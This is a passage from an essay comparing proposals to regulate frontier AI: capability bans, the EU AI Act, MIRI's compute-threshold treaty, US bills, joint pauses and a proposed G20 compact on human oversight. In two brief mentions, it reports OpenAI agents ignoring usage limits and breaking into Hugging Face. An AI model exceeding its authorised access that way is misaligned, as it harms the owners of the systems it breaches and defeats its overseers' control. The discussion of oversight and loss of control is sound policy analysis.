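Sanders and Casar proposed a capability rule in the bill they unveiled on 23 September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Evaluators could test, before any disaster, whether a system matches people across a broad range of tasks. They would still have to decide how many tasks make a broad range and whether to compare the system with an average worker or an expert, and a model might pass under one choice but fail under another.

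This definition likely covers some AI already on sale, as critics of the bill argue in Reason. Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency sets rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including models a company never intends to release. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

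The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the bill's summary gives "unauthorized cyberattacks" as an example. But a model needs the same skill to attack a network with or without permission, so the agency would have to remove the skill or make the model follow limits on its use. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did not follow such limits.

European law regulates capabilities without banning them. The AI Act, as Katalina quotes it, defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or society at scale. The EU's Code of Practice names four such risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code agree to assess these risks and keep them acceptable.

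The EU's list of skills is similar to the British bill's, but the duty attached to it is very different. A European developer may make its model better at hacking if it can show that its safeguards are good enough. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. It therefore uses training compute to decide which models need attention, and capabilities to decide what their developers must do.

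All capability rules have a timing problem, because a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then a dangerous system may already exist.

### Limiting the inputs

The main proposal for limiting inputs is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote it in 2025. They would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute is easier to define and count. Their agreement would set these limits:

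- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** training is prohibited.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** the developer must submit its code, data and planned compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** no approval is necessary.
- **Further training of models that already exist:** nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP.

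Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. One H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At full speed they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster allowed could therefore break the prohibition, but only very slowly.

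The limit is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used three times as much compute, and between 50 and 100 existing models were above it in mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Their prohibitions start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and MIRI's is the strictest. This thousandfold range reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

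### Why the treaty also restricts research

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as software improves. The MIRI researchers use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a run just below the monitoring threshold after n years would be as effective as a run of 10^22 × 3^n FLOP was at the start. That figure reaches 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if efficiency improves 6 times a year, the top of the range that Genewein and colleagues report. From then on, anyone could legally train, without inspection, models as capable as those the treaty originally prohibited.

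Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A regulator who recalculated the threshold once a year could fall behind after a single discovery.

MIRI's treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to spread training across many small sites. It would allow AI built for a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This is more practical than it sounds because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

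*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanisms for checking compliance, but takes no position on where the boundary of restricted research should be. That boundary may be the hardest thing to agree on. For example, a hospital researcher who finds a way to train a model on fewer scans may have discovered something that also works for language models. The treaty would need a rule on whether the researcher may publish it.

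MIRI's treaty partly addresses the problem of thresholds going out of date. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is much faster than amending a treaty, but either country could block a permanent change.

Alongside its input rules, the treaty also defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Nobody would have to prove what the finished system could do, which answers Katalina's main objection.

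MIRI's researchers thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. They warned that once an AI system could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR found in 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, although people were still running the process. A treaty adopted now might therefore have to regulate how companies use the models they already have, which would require more intrusive inspections.

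### A medical model and a coding agent

Two invented examples show how differently the rules work. A hospital group wants to train a model from scratch to find tumours in scans, using 10^23 FLOP. A software company sells a coding agent based on a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and wants to train a better one.

| Rule | Medical model | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that could cause extinction | Lawful, because nobody could plausibly show such a risk | Uncertain until a court decides how dangerous it is |
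| Sanders and Casar's ban | Probably lawful, even if it beats doctors at this one task | Probably banned if it matches people at many other tasks too |
| EU Code of Practice | Not covered, because the model isn't general-purpose | Allowed if the developer keeps the listed risks acceptable |
| MIRI's treaty | Needs approval or an exemption | The existing agent stays available, but training the new one is prohibited |

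The medical model faces more scrutiny under the MIRI treaty, even though it is the less dangerous of the two, because the treaty counts operations whatever their purpose. The technical body could exempt medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. A company might then describe a general model as medical, but inspectors could see the training data and would notice if it included most of the internet as well as medical scans.

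Exempting a whole field is riskier in biology, because the exemption might also cover a vaccine model like the one in the earlier example. An exemption should therefore depend on tests of what the model can do, as well as on its intended use.

The input rule would freeze progress on the coding agent, while the capability rule would take away a product that people already use. A freeze is much less disruptive, but it would be incomplete. MIRI's treaty doesn't count methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts, so the company could keep improving the agent through the software around it. If existing agents can already do much of the work of AI research, the capability rule might be the only one that prevents them from doing it.

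### Three proposals in Congress

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026, American senators expected no progress on the Sanders ban or on two rival AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other serious proposals that members of Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

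| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
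| Explicit power to limit capability growth | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. The original version, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

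Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Its licensing system resembles the way the Trump administration already handles new models, but would give that practice a firmer legal basis. Licensing releases is a reasonable way to regulate models that can hack, because officials can set conditions on who gets access. It would do less about models that developers never intend to release, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

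The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of automated research. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier models. The center could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

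A limit on capability growth would require tests during training and a rule for what happens if a model improves too much, because a company can't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it. A limit on compute is easier to check beforehand but doesn't restrict software improvements. At the growth rates in Genewein and colleagues' report, compute contributes 2 of the 3.6 to 4.6 doublings in effective training power each year, so freezing it would remove only about half of the growth if software kept improving at the same rate.

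The SAFE AI Act would also take effect late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months. If capabilities double every 4 months, they would double 4.5 times in that period, growing about 23-fold. In the earlier example, where danger begins with 160-hour tasks, Congress would have to pass the bill when AI could handle only 7-hour tasks for those measures to start in time.

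The legislation's sponsors are still asking experts for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They could shorten the delay for the parts that need little preparation. For example, companies could start reporting within weeks how much of their research AI does, while hiring and training government evaluators might take a year.

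### When a country should act alone

All three American bills would apply only in the United States, so a limit on capability growth could help foreign developers catch up. Leahy and Alfour still think it is good for any country to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. Because precursors have other uses, Leahy and Alfour would limit them only through international agreements that take effect once a critical mass of countries has joined.

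Their main example is a ban on new American data centres. They argue that companies would respond by building abroad or investing in better algorithms, while China would have no reason to stop. Under the agreements they want instead, countries would check one another and punish violations. Penalties could include export controls on a country that builds too many data centres and sanctions on one that automates too much of its economy.

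The argument for banning only superintelligence assumes that nobody can control a superintelligent system, so a country loses nothing by giving it up. A government that thinks it could control one will see the ban as disarmament. MIRI's researchers doubt that one country acting alone would gain much time. In 2025 they estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years.

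The ControlAI bill seems to break its campaigners' own rule, because it would restrict dual-use precursors in Britain without waiting for other countries. There is little conflict over compute, since the bill mostly requires record-keeping and Britain would keep nearly all of its data centres' value. The ban on automated AI research is also fairly easy to defend, because one can regard the closed loop as an attempt to build superintelligence rather than an ordinary precursor.

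The restrictions on skills are harder to reconcile with Leahy and Alfour's position. A British company could face severe penalties for making a model better at hacking while competitors abroad continued to do so. Leahy and Alfour call this kind of sacrifice a leap of faith when the United States makes it. Because most frontier models come from elsewhere, Britain would sacrifice less, but its restrictions would also do less to prevent superintelligence.

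Parliament could resolve the conflict by delaying only the bill's restrictions on skills until countries with, say, 80% of the world's AI compute had adopted similar ones. The ban on superintelligence and the emergency powers would start immediately. But any country with more than 20% of the compute could then prevent the restrictions from ever starting. Similarly, the 1996 nuclear test ban still hasn't taken effect because several nuclear powers, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

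Countries can also disagree about who should go first. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons after an international system was in place to stop others from building them. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and tested its own bomb three years later. A critical-mass agreement avoids this dispute by binding everyone on the same day, but only if each country can check that the others have stopped.

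### How America gave up its encryption controls

The United States restricted encryption, a dual-use technology, for decades before giving up. It classified encryption as a munition in 1954, so exporting it without permission was a crime. This caused few problems at first, because hardly anyone outside governments needed encryption. Then banks began to use it for transfers, and in the 1970s researchers published ways for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

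By the 1990s, online shopping depended on strong encryption, and American companies had to sell weaker versions of their software abroad. Activists printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program on the internet. The government proposed a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt calls and messages but let police decrypt them with a court order. The government abandoned the idea in 1996 after a backlash from companies, scientists and civil liberties groups.

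In the same year, a federal court in California ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the controls on dual-use goods, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions on retail and open-source products.

Like encryption, hacking skill and openly released models are easy to copy, businesses want them, and restricting them in one country puts that country's companies at a disadvantage. The MIRI treaty's research restrictions would probably face the same legal challenge in the United States if they stopped people from publishing code. A limit on large training runs would be easier to defend, because it regulates the use of machines rather than speech.

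Compute is easier to control than encryption because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which can't be copied the way code can. Nuclear secrecy lasted longer partly because a bomb designer also needed enriched material, which is hard to get unnoticed. This is a reason to control precursors through hardware where possible, although hardware controls become less effective as software becomes more efficient.

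The history of encryption also supports Alfour's idea of a soft point of no return. The controls ended after so many people and businesses had come to depend on encryption that restricting it was hard to sustain, not because officials decided it had become harmless. A government will find it easier to limit a dual-use AI capability before the economy depends on it, and it may already be too late to do that for coding agents.

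### How long a joint pause could last

Even if rival countries agree to a pause, it may become unstable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that can monitor each other at a cost. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret project costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But if chips keep getting better and more numerous during the pause, a secret project can reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond.

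For example, suppose a hidden data centre would need 12 months to repeat the largest training run from before the pause. If the compute a country can hide doubles every year, the same run would take 6 months after one year and 3 months after two. Another country that needs 4 months to find the secret project and respond could act in time at first, but not by the end of the second year.

In Gan's numerical example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but all three periods are far shorter than the decades MIRI's researchers think a pause may need. A long agreement would therefore also have to limit the growth of compute, or make monitoring cheaper fast enough to keep up with that growth.

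A pause by one country looks better in Gan's model. A country that is behind makes progress partly by copying the leader, so it slows down if the leader stops and there is less left to copy. If half of a rival's progress came from copying and all of that stopped at once, closing a six-month gap would take a year. In reality copying would fade gradually, so the rival would need less than a year, but still more than six months. This makes a limit like the one in the SAFE AI Act somewhat less risky while talks continue.

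Governments can also prepare for a pause before agreeing to one. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) relies partly on tracking chips and sending new ones only to monitored data centres. Countries could start counting chips now without giving up any capability. If they wait, there will be more chips to find, and dangerous models may already exist. The paper argues that not training such models would be much cheaper than containing them.

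### The Manchester Compact

Britain's government wants an international agreement before it legislates. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

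Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). For dual-use precursors, this order is closer to Leahy and Alfour's stated position than ControlAI's own bill is. The campaigners disagree with Burnham about superintelligence itself, which they would ban at once, without waiting for partners.

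The G20 is a sensible place to look for a critical mass, because both the United States and China belong to it. But its members usually act by consensus, so an agreement that satisfies all of them may be vague. None of the four announced subjects is a limit on compute or capabilities. Disclosure and independent checks would still help with dual-use skills, because they would give governments evidence without taking tools away from defenders.

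Human oversight matters most for automated research, so the compact's definition of it is important. If rare or hurried approvals count, as they might under ControlAI's bill, a company could automate the whole research loop and still comply. The compact would do more if it required companies to show inspectors that the people giving approval had enough time and information to refuse.
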